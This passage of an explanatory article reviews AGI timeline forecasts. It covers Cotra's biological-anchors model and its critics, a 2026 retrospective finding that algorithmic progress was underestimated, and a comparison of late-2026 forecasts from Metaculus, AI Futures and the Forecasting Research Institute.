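Shorter-term forecasts avoid this problem because events can prove them wrong in either direction. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the estimates with events after six years and concluded that they were about right overall.

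### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

If a lack of computing power has been the main obstacle to AGI, someone who knew how much AGI needs could estimate when it will arrive. Moravec did this by comparing the brain with the retina. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known modern attempt in 2020 with a draft report on "biological anchors". She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, then estimated how soon developers could afford that much.

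Two of the comparisons show how far apart the anchors are. Davidson, who used the anchors in his own report, assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's brain does about 10^24 operations while the person grows up and learns. The other anchor is all the computation done by animals' nervous systems throughout evolution, which Cotra put at about 10^41 operations.

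OpenAI had already used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, within a factor of four of the first anchor, a lifetime's worth of computing (about 10^24 operations). Developers reached 10^24 by about 2022 without getting AGI, which is evidence against the idea that that much computing would be enough. The evolutionary anchor was still 17 orders of magnitude away.

Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the specific criticisms of the method but thought it was still useful for setting limits. Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so a process that used as much computation, guided by people, would seem likely to succeed. That amount of computation is a reasonable upper limit for anyone who thinks computing is what matters, but it doesn't help someone who thinks people still wouldn't know what program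 to run.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In a 2021 essay he pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year when a computer could first draw 20 watts. A machine that works differently from a brain may need far more or far less of any resource. He also argued that AGI would probably come before the 2050s, the centre of Cotra's forecast. He expected somebody to discover a better method by then if deep learning didn't get there first.

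In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) checked Cotra's assumptions using John Crox's comparison of a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had predicted quite accurately how much more developers would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch estimated 200%.

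Effective compute is the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. On Cotra's assumptions, it would have grown 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 2.3 (3.0/1.3) in this threefold difference, and faster growth in computing power accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3.

A small error in the yearly growth rate can shift the forecast date by many years when the total increase required is large. Alexander describes the increase the model required as roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would take almost 22 years to reach that target, in about 2042, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would take less than 12, reaching it in about 2032. Cotra's own date was later than either because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades. In 2022, she moved it to about 2040.

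The anchors mattered less than critics expected. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled each other out, and according to Alexander the forecast hardly changes with only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized system that can plan over hours or days. The error about algorithms mattered more, although Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of how far the computing needed to match an old image-recognition program had fallen, and assumed slower progress for AGI because it was a harder target.

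Alexander also credits two critics. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist had warned that the elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses, such as the one about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the forecast was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those people typically forecast now.

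Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's objection was partly right. Nobody has found a method that makes the old calculations irrelevant, and progress has been fairly smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines, though they shortened because deep learning improved faster than Cotra expected rather than because another method replaced it.

With Epoch's numbers, the later model gives 2030, which Alexander notes is close to what many people now expect. That agreement adds only limited support, because people partly base their expectations on the same trends. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also very uncertain, and most of the gain may appear only in the largest models. Most importantly, his review tested predictions of how fast effective compute would grow, but nobody can test how much of it AGI requires until someone builds one.

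### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a text conversation test and three other tests | August 2028 |
| AI Futures, at the start of 2026 | AI can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company | 2029 to 2031 |
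| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder versions of such tests and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. These dates come from July 2026, when each question had over 1,800 forecasters. The weaker version requires one system to pass a text-only imitation test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old video game. The stronger version adds a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine, a programming test and an exam that covers many academic subjects. It also requires the system to build a model car, so it is partly a forecast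 about robots.

AI Futures, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses its model on automated programming because it expects AI that can program to speed up AI research. A system that automates programming could still be worse than people at law or teaching. Around the start of 2026, the group's forecast moved from 2027 to about 2031, although one author put his own date at about 2029.

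The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people who did unusually well in past forecasting contests. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. Someone with both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, so their overall median would be later.

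Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts a great deal. In 2023 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was whether all human occupations could be fully automated, they put the 50% date at 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference must come mostly from how the researchers imagined the two situations.

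Cautious forecasters have so far underestimated AI's progress on tests. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, the typical superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

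However, mathematics problems have checkable answers, while the institute's definition of AGI covers every kind of office job. A forecaster could be ten years too pessimistic about the Olympiad and still be right about 2050. Bolder forecasters have made mistakes too. AI Futures, for example, moved its date two to four years later.

By Davidson's formula, the chance of AGI within the next ten years is between 2.6% and 12%, depending on how one counts attempts. Metaculus forecasters give about a 50% chance within six years. No reasonable way of counting past failures would raise the formula's estimate that high. The forecasters are relying on how capable recent systems are and how fast they have been improving, which the formula leaves out.
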